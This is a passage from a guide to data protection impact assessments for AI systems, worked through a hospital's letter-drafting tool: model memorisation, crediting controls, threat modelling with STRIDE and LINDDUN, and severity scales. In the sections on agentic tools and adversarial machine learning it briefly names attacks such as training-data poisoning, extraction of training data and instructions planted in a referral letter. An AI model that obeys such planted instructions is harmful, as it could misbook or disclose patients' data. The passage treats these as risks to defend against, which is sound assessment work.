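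The method fits machine learning less well. The table of supporting assets in the CNIL's *PIA, knowledge bases* (2018) covers hardware, software, networks, people, paper documents and the channels that carry them. It has no separate entry for a trained model. Training data are also hard to place because they are both personal data about former patients and a component that determines how the tool treats current ones. The hospital should enter them in both lists.

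The main assets particular to machine learning are listed below, with the hospital's tool as the example.

| Asset | In the hospital | How it could harm people |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Past consultation letters | A thief learns diagnoses; too few letters on rare diseases lead to poor drafts |
| Labels | Doctors' ratings of earlier drafts | Hasty ratings teach the model to leave out warnings |
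| Test set | Letters held back to measure errors | If the same letters are in the training data, the error rate looks too low |
| Weights | The numbers in the fine-tuned model | Someone copies or alters them |
| Prompts | Standing instructions and the doctor's dictation | A careless edit removes allergies from every letter |
| Retrieval store | Searchable index of patient records | The search returns another patient's record |
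| Logs | Stored dictations and drafts | They are a second copy of medical data, perhaps with weaker access rules |
| Interfaces | The doctor's screen and the link to the host | An outsider gets in |
| Human reviewers | Doctors who check the drafts | Tired doctors sign without reading |

A long list of assets becomes unmanageable, so the EDPB advises grouping them by module, technical layer or function. It also advises keeping the device-by-device inventory elsewhere and using the same groups in the risk assessment. The hospital could group its prompts and retrieval store as "the drafting application", but it should list assets separately if their protections are very different. For example, if an outside host stores the logs and an internal server stores the training letters, a single entry for "data storage" would hide the weaker protection.

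### When a trained model contains personal data

Personal data used to train a model may remain "absorbed" in its parameters, in the words of the EDPB, and someone may be able to extract them, even though the model usually holds no records that anyone could look up. The EDPB therefore requires a case-by-case assessment of whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous.

Some models are never anonymous because their purpose is to provide data about the people they learned from, such as a model fine-tuned on recordings of a person to imitate their voice. Any other model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if two things are both very improbable:

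- that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training data directly from the model;
- that someone could obtain such data by querying the model, whether they meant to or not.

The EDPB requires the likelihood to be "insignificant" "for any data subject", so a low average is not enough. A model that readily reproduces one letter out of 200,000 is not anonymous. The assessor considers all the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given their cost, the time they take and the available technology. A public model may therefore need tougher tests than one that only a few employees can access.

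The CNIL's *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (January 2026), a more practical guide for providers, lists signs that a model may have memorised personal data. Several concern the training data, such as names and exact dates of birth, rare cases and duplicates. Others concern the model, such as a large number of parameters relative to the amount of data, or training without differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any one person's data can affect the result. The hospital's model shows at least three signs: the hospital fine-tuned it on personal data, some patients have rare diseases, and the model is meant to produce text similar to the letters it was trained on.

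The absence of these signs does not prove that a model is anonymous. In most cases, the CNIL expects the provider to attack its own model and see what it reveals. Passing such a test is also limited evidence, because a model that resists one attack may not resist another. No standard set of tests exists yet, but the CNIL's *PANAME* describes an 18-month project with other French bodies to build a shared software library for such tests.

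The CNIL gives a similar example, in which a hospital trains a model on public text and then on medical reports with direct identifiers removed. Simple queries extract personal data from the public text, but the hospital has not yet extracted any from the medical reports. It can either stop testing and rate extraction of the medical data as highly likely, on the assumption that simple attacks could work there too, or try stronger attacks and estimate that likelihood separately. For any gap in testing, it is sensible to assume the higher risk until further tests support a lower estimate.

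The CNIL also accepts that the use of a system built around a model that is not anonymous may fall outside the GDPR, as far as the data in the model are concerned, if nobody can reach the model through the system and attack tests show that the likelihood of extracting personal data is insignificant. This might help an outside clinic that only uses the tool through a web page, but it would not help the hospital, which holds the model file itself. The clinic would still process personal data whenever a doctor dictated a letter.

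The hospital's model can therefore have three roles at once:

- It is a supporting asset, because the tool cannot draft letters without it and a corrupted version could leave out a drug.
- It is personal data if it retains details of former patients, so it needs a legal basis, a retention period and a plan for requests to erase data.
- It is a risk source, because memorisation is a cause from which a disclosure could arise.

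The hospital should make an entry for each role, link the entries with one reference number and score the disclosure only once. The risk statement could be: "Because the model has memorised letters about rare diseases, it may reproduce a former patient's diagnosis in another patient's letter during 2027, and the former patient would lose control of a medical secret."

If the evidence that a model is anonymous is unclear, it is safer to treat the model as personal data. The EDPB considers that a supervisory authority may find a breach of the duty to demonstrate compliance if it cannot confirm that the measures to anonymise the model were effective. Treating the model as personal data may mean retraining it to remove one person's data. But if the provider wrongly claims the model is anonymous and someone later extracts personal data from it, the CNIL may require the provider to retrain or withdraw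 it. The CNIL also recommends repeating the analysis regularly, because extraction techniques improve.

### What evidence an existing control needs

An existing control is a measure that is already in place, or already part of the planned design, when the assessor first scores the risks. Crediting a control means giving a risk a lower score because of it. The EDPB defines three levels of implementation but does not fix how much credit each earns. A workable rule would be:

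| Status | Meaning in the EDPB explainer | Credit before launch | Credit in a live system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned | Identified as necessary, but not yet deployed | Yes, if the launch depends on it | None |
| Partially implemented | Some elements work, but important ones are missing | As above for the missing elements | Only for the elements that work |
| Implemented | Works in the live environment, with evidence | Full | Full |

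It is reasonable to credit planned controls in a DPIA before launch, because otherwise every new system would look unprotected. The EDPB counts a control as implemented only if it works in the live environment, and a new system has no live environment yet. Almost every control is therefore still a plan, apart from shared protections such as the hospital's login system. Because a plan doesn't protect anyone once the tool is running, the hospital should make each credited control a condition of the launch and score the risk again if the control is not ready.

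Assessors can also misjudge partial controls. If eight of ten clinics have restricted access to the logs, the assessor should not reduce the likelihood by 80% for everyone. Patients of the other two clinics have no protection and need their own score.

The evidence should show that the control works against the specific event. A policy that doctors must read every draft shows only that the hospital wants them to. Suppose the hospital plants 50 errors in test drafts and the doctors catch 30, or 60%. If the tool mixes up patients in 1 of every 1,000 drafts and produces 20,000 drafts a year, the expected number of uncaught mix-ups falls from 20 to 8. This estimate may be optimistic, because doctors who know about a test probably read more carefully. Encrypting the server doesn't count as a control against mix-ups, because it does nothing to prevent them.

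The CNIL's *PIA, templates* (2018) provide a simple format for describing existing controls. For each security control, the organisation describes how it has implemented the measure or justifies why it has not, then marks it as acceptable or open to improvement. The CNIL also suggests planning what to do if a control stops working.

### Unproved assurances from suppliers

If the supplier assures the hospital that its model "does not memorise personal data" but provides no test results, the hospital should score the risk as if the model could memorise such data. It can then ask who tested the model, when, how and with what results. The EDPB expects a developer's own documentation to contain all of this information. The EDPS adds other useful items, such as the origin of the training data, the system's accuracy for different groups of people, and its known biases and limits.

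A contractual promise is better than a claim in a brochure, but it mainly determines who pays if something goes wrong. For anonymity, the CNIL accepts contractual guarantees only as a complement to technical measures.

A hospital may have little power to make a large technology company reveal its tests, but it can accept an independent audit as evidence without repeating it, and it can run its own tests through the interface. It also has to check that the evidence covers the version it uses, because a supplier's test of the original model cannot show whether the fine-tuned version has memorised the hospital's letters.

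The hospital must also consider whether the supplier trained the model lawfully. If a model retains personal data, the EDPB expects the organisation that deploys it to assess this appropriately, for instance by looking at where the data came from and whether an authority or court has found an infringement. This check should be more detailed when the deployment poses greater risks.

### The two meanings of "inherent risk"

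In much security practice, inherent risk is the risk without any controls. A security textbook from Packt gives the formula "Residual Risk = Inherent Risk - Controls". The EDPB instead uses "inherent risk" for the level the controller assigns to the planned processing with its initial set of planned measures. Residual risk is what remains after the controller adds further measures because the first result was too high.

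Security specialists also differ on whether inherent risk takes existing controls into account. LogicGate's *Celebrating Data Privacy Day* defines it as risk without controls, but also quotes the FAIR Institute, which promotes a method for quantifying risk and includes existing controls in its definition. According to Kovrr's *Inherent Risk*, some methods call risk without controls "gross" and use "inherent" only for risk with baseline controls.

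The difference can change a decision. Suppose the hospital scores the risk that a letter contains another patient's diagnosis. It rates likelihood and severity from 1 to 4, multiplies them, and has decided in advance that a score of 8 or more requires further measures. The planned design limits the search to the right patient's record and requires a doctor to check each draft. The hospital is also considering an automatic comparison of names.

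| Situation | Likelihood | Severity | Score | Security reading | EDPB reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 4 | 3 | 12 | Inherent | Not scored |
| Planned design | 2 | 3 | 6 | Residual | Inherent |
| With name comparison added | 1 | 3 | 3 | Residual | Residual |

If a manager asks for the inherent risk, the security team answers 12 and the data protection officer answers 6. Only 12 is above the limit, although both scores describe the same tool. The security team calls the score of 6 "residual", while the data protection officer calls it "inherent".

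The security reading shows how much the score depends on the controls. A score of 6 is less reassuring if it would return to 12 when the controls failed. But a system without any controls is hard to imagine. For the hospital's tool, it is unclear whether this would mean removing the doctor's check, the passwords, or even the training that makes the model follow instructions. The EDPB's reading is the better basis for a decision because it describes a system the hospital might actually launch. The assessor can still show how much the score depends on the controls by noting what it would be if the most important one failed.

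Kovrr considers consistency more important than the choice of definition. That is true within one register, but organisations also exchange scores with suppliers and authorities, so it is safer to write "initial risk, with the planned controls" next to each score. The EDPB's wording may also change, since it planned to finalise the template after the consultation closed on 9 June 2026 (EDPB, 2026).

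### How double counting arises

Confusion over inherent risk can lead a team to count a control twice. If the security team receives the data protection officer's 6, which already accounts for the doctor's check, and mistakes it for the risk without controls, it may deduct the check again and report a 3, even though nothing in the hospital has changed.

The EDPB template makes the same mistake easy. Controllers record their measures before they identify the risks, and record additional measures afterwards. The law firm Reed Smith (2026) criticises this order because nobody can judge whether a measure is adequate before knowing which risk it should reduce, and because controllers must work out for themselves which measures belong where. An assessor could easily enter the doctor's check as part of the design and again as an additional measure.

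Double counting can also happen within the first score. The EDPB lets assessors adjust the product of likelihood and severity for "modulating factors", and its examples of factors that lower the risk include the measures already in the design. If the doctor's check has already reduced the likelihood from 4 to 2, it cannot also justify lowering the result from "medium" to "low".

Reed Smith suggests explicitly mapping measures to risks. To do this, the hospital can number each control and record which risk it reduces, whether it affects likelihood or severity, and whether it counts in the initial or the residual score. A control may reduce several risks, but the hospital should count it only once for each risk. If the hospital later improves a control, for example by giving doctors more time to read each draft, only the improvement counts as an additional measure.

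## Finding risk sources and threats

After describing the system and recording its controls, the assessor identifies what could go wrong. Mistakes at this step are hard to repair because a later reviewer can correct a poor score but will probably not notice a threat that nobody listed.

### Sources, threats, vulnerabilities and impacts

A threat is an event or circumstance that could adversely affect people's rights and freedoms. The EDPB gives linking, identifying, inaccuracy and data disclosure as examples. A risk source is anything that can give rise to a threat, such as a long retention period, a software bug or an attacker. The impact is what people suffer if the threat occurs.

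A vulnerability is a weakness that lets a source do damage, such as an unpatched server. The EDPB doesn't define the term separately and includes weaknesses among its examples of risk sources. *AI Privacy Risks & Mitigations* (Barberá, 2025), a report on large language models for the EDPB's expert programme, separates vulnerabilities from threats, which it describes as "external factors" that may exploit them. It also borrows the term "hazard", a potential source of harm, from product safety. Barberá warns that these explanations are informal and that the coming European standard on risk management will replace them with official ones. Until then, an assessor who copies entries from one document to another has to translate the terms. For example, Barberá would call a thief a threat, while the EDPB would call the thief a risk source and the theft a threat.

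Two examples from the hospital's letter-drafting tool show how the terms fit together:

| Term | A theft | A tool that works as designed |
|---|---|---|
| Risk source | A thief who wants medical data | A search function set to return the whole patient record |
| Vulnerability | An unpatched server at the hosting company | None needed |
| Threat | The thief copies the stored dictations | A letter to an optician mentions a psychiatric diagnosis |
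| Impact | Patients lose control of medical secrets | The patient is ashamed and stops seeing the optician |

Often several events lie between the source and the harm. For example, someone tampers with the training letters, the model learns a wrong dose, that dose appears in a letter, and a patient takes it. A workable convention is to record the threat as the last event the hospital could observe before someone is harmed, which here is the letter with the wrong dose. Everything earlier goes into the list of sources.

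### Bias as a source, a threat or an impact

Bias is hard to place because people use the word for a source, a threat and an impact. Suppose the hospital's tool learned from very few letters about patients who speak through an interpreter. "Bias" can mean the skewed training data, which is a source. It can mean that drafts for these patients leave out follow-up instructions more often, which is a threat. It can also mean the worse care they receive, which is an impact and may also be discrimination in law.

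Suppose the hospital writes 2,000 letters a year for such patients, and 3% of the drafts omit instructions, compared with 1% for everyone else. That makes 60 faulty drafts a year, 40 more than at the 1% rate. If the register has separate rows for "unrepresentative data", "unequal errors" and "discrimination", all three describe the same 60 drafts, and adding the rows together would wrongly count them as 180.

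This mistake is easy to make when working from official lists. The EDPS has five entries on bias: poor data quality, biased training data, overfitting (where a model memorises its training data instead of learning general patterns), bias from the algorithm's design, and misreading of the output by those who analyse or use it. All five are sources in the EDPB's terms, and each could lead to the same missing instruction.

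To avoid the triple count, each row should cover one event, one affected group and one harm, and list every cause of the event in its source column. The assessor can test any two rows by imagining a single incident, such as an omission from one patient's letter. If the incident would be an example of both rows and the patient would suffer the same harm, the rows describe one risk and the assessor should merge them. The row should still list each source separately, because each may need a different remedy.

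Discrimination goes in the harm column, where it can raise the severity. It needs its own row only if another event causes it, such as a booking tool offering these patients later appointments.

An impact can also become a source. If the hospital trains the next version of the model on this year's signed letters, the training data will include their omissions. The assessor should add this feedback loop to the sources in the existing row, because it makes the same omission more frequent rather than creating a new event.

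### Threats in a system that works as designed

The EDPB's template has separate fields for as-designed threats and deviation threats. As-designed threats remain even if the system works perfectly and everyone follows the rules. They come mainly from the data, the purpose, and the nature, scope and context of the processing. Deviation threats come from malfunctions, mistakes, abuse and attacks. For these, the controller must consider at least illegitimate access to data, unwanted changes to data and the disappearance of data. The controller then scores the threats from both fields together.

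Organisations that leave the whole search to their security team tend to find only deviations. Two US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) analyses of DNA sequencing show why. *Cybersecurity Threat Modeling the Genomic Data Sequencing Workflow* (Pulivarti, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) presents ten "key" security threats to a laboratory that receives DNA samples and returns digital sequences. In all ten, an intruder or malicious software tampers with data or equipment, takes data out, or impersonates a trusted party.

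NIST's *Genomic Data Threat Modeling* (2025), a draft companion paper, covers privacy in the same kind of workflow. In one threat, anyone who sees a receiving clerk hand a sample to a technician known to work on a particular disease can link the sample, and so perhaps its donor, to that disease. This can happen without anyone breaking in or misdirecting anything, and better passwords would not prevent it.

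Pulivarti and colleagues chose their ten from a longer list and say that privacy needs separate work, so they did not leave this threat out through carelessness. A security method is used to find someone who breaks a rule, so it helps little when the rules themselves expose people. NIST's *Threat Modeling Approach* adds that a privacy threat can be a failure to act, such as not telling people how an organisation will use their data.

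Model errors are a borderline case. The EDPB lists inaccuracy among its examples of as-designed threats but puts malfunctions with the deviations. A statistical model always makes some errors, so it is reasonable to treat errors as designed if they fall within the rate the organisation accepted, and as a deviation if they exceed it. If the hospital accepted that an average of 2% of drafts would be incomplete, the tool can meet that target even if 3% of drafts for patients with interpreters are incomplete. The instructions missing from those drafts are then an as-designed threat, and there is no fault to repair.

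### Working from assets and data flows

One way to find threats is to trace how data moves through the system. The assessor draws a diagram of the outside parties, processes, data stores, and the flows between them. Most of these come from the list of assets. The assessor then goes through the diagram with a fixed list of threat types.

For security, the usual list is STRIDE, an acronym of six types: spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action one has taken), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege (gaining functions one should not have). Not every type applies to every element. Pulivarti and colleagues reproduce the standard mapping:

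| Element | Threat types to check |
|---|---|
| Outside party | Spoofing, repudiation |
| Process | All six |
| Data store | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service, sometimes repudiation |
| Data flow | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service |

They value STRIDE because its structure keeps a team from ignoring parts of the diagram and because beginners can use it. Its weakness, in their view, is that it doesn't show how a threat could become a real risk. An attacker may have to get past several other protections first.

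For privacy, the best-known counterpart is LINDDUN, which researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium developed. Its seven threat types, as NIST defines them, are below with examples from the hospital.

| Type | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Linking | Associating data items to learn more about a person or group | The hosting company notices weekly dictations about one patient from the cancer clinic |
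| Identifying | Learning who someone is when that is undesirable | A letter without a name describes the only local patient with a rare disease |
| Non-repudiation | A person cannot deny a claim about them | A stored recording proves that a patient mentioned drug use |
| Detecting | Noticing that someone is involved | A log entry shows that a patient attended the HIV clinic |
| Data disclosure | Avoidable transfer of data across a boundary | The tool sends the hosting company more of the record than it needs |
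| Unawareness and unintervenability | Informing, involving or empowering people too little | Former patients don't know that their letters trained the model |
| Non-compliance | Not following laws, standards or good practice | No contract covers the hosting company's work |

According to The Open University's *Privacy Threat Modeling Frameworks*, most companies think mainly of data disclosure and non-compliance. The method is therefore most likely to add something on the other five types of threat.

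A detailed log of who did what counts as a protection under STRIDE, which lists security threats, but can count as a threat under LINDDUN, which lists privacy threats. The log protects security by making it harder for people to deny their actions. It can threaten privacy for the same reason, because people may want to be able to deny some of what they did. An assessor who uses only one of the two lists will miss either the log's security benefit or its privacy risk.

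NIST's *What could go wrong?* applies LINDDUN to nine data flows in the sequencing laboratory. For each flow, the team noted the sender, the recipient and the purpose, considered the seven threat types, and used LINDDUN's "threat trees", which break each type into more specific threats. For the clerk's delivery to the technician, they kept linking and gave a reason for dismissing each of the other six types. They dismissed unawareness, for example, because the donor had given informed consent. The team kept ten threats from the 63 combinations of flow and type, and seven of the ten were forms of linking.

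Neither list has a type for wrong output or discrimination. NIST supplements LINDDUN with PANOPTIC, a catalogue of privacy threat actions from the US research organisation MITRE. This did identify bias as a concern, since unbalanced samples could distort research. But none of the five attack scenarios NIST built for its main example includes bias, perhaps because an unbalanced sample is hard to describe as an attack.

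### Working from harms and from the people affected

The assessor can also work backwards from what people could lose. Recital 75 of the GDPR and the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights list harms and rights to start from. For each one, the assessor asks which event would directly cause the harm, then what could cause that event, and continues until the answer is an asset or a design decision. Engineers draw the formal version of this analysis as a "fault tree". *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have applied fault trees to society-wide risks, so the method can cover more than technical faults.

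The result depends on which harms the assessor can imagine, so it makes sense to ask the people who would suffer them. Barberá recommends an "ethical matrix" to identify who could be directly or indirectly affected, how they are involved, and how the system could affect them. For the hospital, the matrix would include patients, former patients, relatives, doctors, and the secretaries who used to type the letters. Concrete questions such as "What happened the last time a letter was wrong?" probably work better than abstract ones such as "Which risks do you see?" because they are easier to answer.

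The EDPB's template has a field for the views of data subjects or their representatives. A controller that did not involve them must explain why doing so was inappropriate or impossible. The field comes after the risk assessment, so an assessor who fills in the template in order will hear from patients only after scoring the risks. It is better to ask them while threats can still be added to the list. Complaints, usage logs and whistleblower reports, which Barberá suggests as evidence, can help where direct consultation is difficult.

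### Two methods on the same system

The table below compares two short analyses of the hospital's tool. The first applies STRIDE and LINDDUN to five data flows: dictation to the hosting company, patient records to the model, drafts to the doctor, copies to the logs, and signed letters to the recipients. The second works backwards from four harms: wrong treatment, delayed treatment, exposure of a secret, and worse care for some groups.

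| Threat | Found from data flows | Found from harms | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider reads drafts with a stolen password | Yes | Yes | Deviation |
| A careless edit to the standing instructions removes allergies from letters | Yes | Yes | Deviation |
| The hosting company's service fails and letters go out late | Yes | Yes | Deviation |
| A letter contains another patient's diagnosis | Yes | Yes | Deviation |
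| A letter to an optician mentions a psychiatric diagnosis | Yes | Yes | As designed |
| The hosting company's staff read dictations while troubleshooting | Yes | No | As designed |
| Former patients cannot object to the use of their letters for training | Yes | No | As designed |
| A letter states a dose that the doctor never dictated | No | Yes | Depends on the accepted error rate |
| A draft leaves out a follow-up appointment | No | Yes | Depends on the accepted error rate |
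| Letters for patients with interpreters are less complete | No | Yes | As designed |

Starting from the data flows gives seven threats and starting from the harms gives eight, with five in common. An analyst who starts from the harms looks first at the letter and so misses the logs, which patients never see. The analyst also misses the former patients, whose loss of control over their data has no visible medical consequence. An analyst who starts from the data flows misses an invented dose, because the draft goes from the right sender to the right recipient and nobody has tampered with it.

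A more patient team might have found more with either method, but each method's gaps come from its starting point. Data-flow analysis alone is a poor choice for an AI system whose output affects people, because it tends to miss the errors that AI is most likely to introduce. An analysis that starts only from harms would leave much of the back office unexamined.

Neither pass in this example finds a risk that a teenage patient might mention if asked. Her parents open her post, so they could learn about a pregnancy from a correct letter sent to the right address.

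### Catalogues and their limits

A catalogue lists threats or sources that other people have identified. It works best as a check after the assessor's own search, because an assessor who starts with a ready-made list may stop at the end of it. The assessor also has to work out whether each entry is a source, a threat or an impact, since most catalogues mix the three.

Catalogues from data protection authorities and their experts are organised around the law. The EDPS describes 14 risks: one about systems that nobody can interpret or explain, five on fairness, two on accuracy, one on data minimisation, three on security and two on people's rights over their data. For most of them, it also names the stages of the system's life at which the risk can arise, and whether it concerns organisations that develop a system, buy one, or both. This makes the list useful to buyers, as does its separate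 entry for "unclear information from the AI system provider". One entry includes data drift, where the world changes after training. The EDPS gives the example of a credit-scoring model trained on data from a stable economy and then used in a crisis.

The EDPS guidance has a technical focus, so it has no section on lawfulness or purpose limitation, for instance. It also leaves out ordinary security threats such as phishing, so the assessor has to find those in other sources.

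Barberá's table for large language models lists 11 risks. For each, it gives the GDPR articles at stake, an example, the types of service it applies to, and whether it concerns the provider, the deployer or both. Some entries are specific enough to use at once, such as wrongly classifying training data as anonymous, or a provider reusing customers' prompts for training. Most entries are breaches of law, such as "unlawful unlimited storage of personal data", so the assessor still has to work out who would be harmed and how. One entry, a possible adverse impact on people's fundamental rights, is so broad that almost any harm would fit. Barberá discusses overreliance and manipulation outside the table, so an assessor who copies only the table will miss them. Her technical analysis dates from March 2025, which is old for this technology.

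The 40 risk sources that Schnitzer and colleagues derived from the AI Act are closer to engineering. They fall into three clusters:

- Data and data governance has 17 sources, including inaccurate labels, unrepresentative data and leaks of sensitive information.
- Human-AI interaction has 13, including automation bias (relying too much on a system's output), poorly trained overseers and the lack of a way to stop the system.
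- Technical and cybersecurity has 10, including insufficient accuracy, feedback loops and poisoned training data.

Schnitzer and colleagues say the requirements behind the list do not explicitly address explainability, distribution shift (a difference between training data and real use) or emergent behaviour, which other AI risk taxonomies typically cover. The point about explainability is a little puzzling, because the list includes "AI output lacks interpretability", but the other two gaps are clear. Schnitzer and colleagues also left out the Act's prohibited practices, its rules on general-purpose models and its recitals. Some entries overlap. The list has both "vulnerability against cybersecurity-related attacks" and "model poisoning", which is one such attack, so an assessor who gives each entry its own row will count some risks twice.

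The MIT AI Risk Repository has a wider scope than EU law. According to Irigoyen and colleagues, it combines existing classifications into two taxonomies. One sorts risks by which entity causes them, whether it acts intentionally, and when. The other sorts them into seven domains: discrimination and toxic output, breaches of privacy or security, false information, misuse by malicious actors, problems in how people interact with AI, damage to society, the economy or the environment, and failures or limits of the AI itself.

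The domains help analysts notice harms that a data protection catalogue leaves out, such as misinformation or environmental damage. They work less well as rows in a register, because "discrimination" describes an impact and "malicious actors" describes a source, so one incident could belong to both. A repository built from earlier classifications can also have the same gaps they do.

NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* is much narrower. It classifies attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and by the stage of the system's life. Broadly, an attacker can corrupt the training data or the model, craft inputs that cause wrong outputs, extract information about the training data, or plant instructions in material that a language model will read. The taxonomy gives a security team more detail than STRIDE, but it cannot help with as-designed threats or honest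 mistakes because every entry involves an attacker.

For most deployers, one catalogue based on data protection law and one about AI failures should be enough. A third will mostly repeat their entries under other names.

### Reasonably foreseeable misuse

Providers must evaluate reasonably foreseeable misuse. Article 3(13) of the AI Act defines this as use outside the intended purpose that a provider could reasonably expect, either because of how people behave or because the system interacts with other software, whether or not that software uses AI. This includes misuse by people who intend no harm.

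The assessment therefore starts with the hospital's purpose statement, which limits the tool to drafting outpatient letters for a doctor to check and sign. For each group of users, the assessor can ask what they could easily do with the tool that this statement excludes, and why they might want to. A tired doctor might sign letters without reading them, a junior doctor might ask the tool which drug to prescribe, and a secretary might use it to summarise a patient's record for an insurer. The assessor can also consider how the tool interacts with other software. If a family doctor's system automatically copies medication details from incoming letters, an error that a human reader might have noticed ends up in another record.

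Misuse is easier to foresee if it saves the user time, the interface allows it, or people have already done it with an earlier version or a similar product. Support requests and logs are good evidence of past misuse. The provider could not reasonably be expected to foresee that a doctor would dictate a novel and sell it as a patient's memoir.

A misuse stays on the list even if the instructions ban it, because the ban shows that the provider foresaw it. The ban may lower the estimated likelihood, but only if there is evidence that users obey it. The GDPR has no equivalent term, but a controller can record the same scenarios as deviations, a category in which the EDPB already includes staff who exceed their authorised use.

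### Systems that act through tools

Some AI systems can use software tools to search databases, send messages, make bookings or run code, as well as write text for a person to read. Suppose the hospital lets its system send signed letters and book the follow-up appointments mentioned in them. When the system only drafted letters, a doctor could correct its mistakes, but a wrong booking takes effect at once.

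The catalogues contain little specific to "agentic" systems, which carry out tasks with some independence. All 11 risks in Barberá's table apply to agentic models, but each applies to other models too. The 2026 list by Schnitzer and colleagues includes adversarial input, inadequate options for monitoring, and missing functions for intervening or stopping. These all matter more once a system can act, but the list has no entry for a system with excessive permissions.

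The EDPB's 2026 examples of deviations are more helpful than they first appear. They include wrong access rights, access that somebody forgot to remove, and data sent to the wrong recipient. The EDPB doesn't tie them to AI, but they fit if the assessor treats the system as a member of staff with its own user account. The hospital would then look for these sources:

- The system has wider permissions than its task needs. It has to create appointments, but its account can also cancel them.
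- It reads text that contains instructions. A referral letter from outside could include a sentence that the model treats as a command.
- It carries an error from one step to the next. A misheard date becomes a booking, then a reminder, then a note that the patient failed to attend.
- It takes actions that nobody can reverse, such as sending a letter to an employer.
- It keeps its access after the task has ended or the hospital has changed suppliers.

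Each tool also adds a flow to the data-flow diagram. For every tool, the assessor should note what the system can read, change and send, and when a person sees the result. If several steps pass before a person sees it, the earlier analysis of the doctor's check no longer applies, because the harm may occur before the doctor checks the result.

### When the list is complete enough

Article 9 of the AI Act covers known and reasonably foreseeable risks. This standard is more realistic than the EDPB's instruction that controllers identify "all possible risk sources", because no list of threats is ever complete. An assessor therefore has to show that the search was systematic enough to find what a careful person could have foreseen.

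A defensible rule is to stop when four conditions hold:

1. For every data flow, each applicable threat type has either a threat or a written reason why none applies.
2. For every group of affected people, the assessor has considered both as-designed threats and deviations, including foreseeable misuse.
3. Every entry in two catalogues, one on data protection and one on AI, matches a threat on the list or has a reason for its dismissal.
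4. Someone who took no part in the earlier work makes a fresh search and finds no new threat, only new wordings or sources for threats already on the list.

The condition on data flows extends a check that Pulivarti and colleagues describe for STRIDE. If the mapping includes repudiation by an outside party but the team's table does not, the empty cell is a gap to examine. Pulivarti and colleagues also recommend comparing the team's threats with published threats and real incidents in the same field.

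Reasons for dismissal should rest on facts that somebody can check later, such as "the device has no remote login". "Unlikely" is a poor reason, because likelihood is assessed during scoring. In a similar example from Pulivarti and colleagues, an organisation decides to accept a threat, and the record shows that the threat needs another look if someone later adds remote access. A new model version, data source, tool or group of users should likewise prompt a review of the parts of the list that depend on it.

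Two assessors who search independently can also estimate how many threats they have missed, using a method that biologists use to count animals. Suppose one finds 20 threats, the other finds 15, and 12 appear on both lists. The second assessor found 12 of the first one's 20, or 60%. If the second assessor finds about 60% of all threats, the total is about 15 / 0.6 = 25. Together they have found 20 + 15 − 12 = 23, so roughly two are missing.

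The estimate assumes that all threats are equally easy to find, which is never quite true. Both assessors will notice the stolen password but may overlook the parents who open the post, so the real number of missing threats is probably higher. A large overlap therefore doesn't prove that the list is complete, but a small one is a useful warning that it isn't. If the two had shared only 5 threats, the estimate would be 60 in total against 30 found, and it would be too early to stop looking.

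## Judging severity and likelihood

Each threat on the list needs a judgement of how serious the harm would be and how likely the threat is to occur. It makes sense to start with severity, because likelihood usually takes more work to estimate and an assessor who already knows which harms are most serious can spend the testing budget on those. Gasiola and colleagues call this a "severity-first" approach and argue that the AI Act implies it, because the Act bans some practices however unlikely the harm is. The EDPB also accepts that severity alone may make a risk unacceptable.

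The assessor should keep minor harms on the list until they have at least a rough estimate of how many people each one affects, because some, like the job site's hidden vacancies, are small for each person but affect a great many.

### What makes a harm severe

Most methods use some version of five factors: gravity, duration, reversibility, and the number and vulnerability of the people affected. Missing cancer treatment is worse than missing a routine check-up (gravity), and a month without benefits is worse than a day without them (duration). A hospital can correct a wrong date in a letter, but it can't undo the disclosure of a psychiatric diagnosis to an optician (reversibility).

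The same event can be more serious for a vulnerable person. If a faulty system withholds €200 for two weeks, someone with savings may hardly notice, while someone without them may be unable to pay the rent. An assessor who scores the average recipient will miss this difference, so it is better to score the vulnerable group separately. The EDPB lists children, patients, workers and migrants as examples of people who may be dependent or vulnerable.

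Unlike the other factors, the number of people affected doesn't change what any one person suffers. Methods differ in where they count it.

### A published scale

The CNIL has published a four-level scale with examples of physical, material and moral harm for each. The table shows some of these examples for each level.

| Level | What people may experience | Physical | Material | Moral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
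| 1 Negligible | Nothing, or small inconveniences that they get over easily | Passing headaches | Time lost repeating formalities; spam | Annoyance; fear of losing control over one's data |
| 2 Limited | Significant inconveniences that they can overcome with some difficulty | Minor illness | Unexpected charges; a missed promotion; dearer insurance | Tarnished reputation; intimidation on social networks |
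| 3 Significant | Significant consequences that they should be able to overcome, but only with serious difficulty | Lasting harm from improper care | Loss of a job or home; refusal of a home loan | Depression; blackmail; a feeling of discrimination |
| 4 Maximum | Significant or irreversible consequences that they may never overcome | Death; permanent impairment | Substantial debts; inability to work | Loss of family ties; a criminal penalty |

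The assessor picks the level whose general description best fits the expected harm. The harm from including the psychiatric diagnosis in the letter to the optician would probably be level 3, which the CNIL assigns to invasions of privacy that cause irreversible damage.

The general descriptions are more useful than the examples, which the CNIL says can vary greatly with the context. Some examples are hard to defend, such as "Lack of adequate care for a dependent person", which appears under level 1 although a person who cannot feed themselves could die from it. Several of the moral examples also depend on what people feel. The assessor should score what people lose, whether or not they notice. A woman who never learns that a job site hid well-paid vacancies from her does not feel discriminated against, but she has still lost the chance of a job.

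The scale also reflects its origin in data security. The CNIL lets assessors raise or lower the level for factors such as how easily the data identify someone and how many recipients there are, but these factors do not include the number of people harmed.

Some events fit several severity levels. If a letter leaves out a follow-up appointment, most patients will ring the hospital and lose ten minutes (level 1), but a few may go without cancer treatment (level 4). A single score would either hide the deaths or overstate the harm from most omissions, so the hospital should split the risk into two rows, one for routine appointments and one for urgent ones, and estimate the likelihood of each.

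### Building severity from parts

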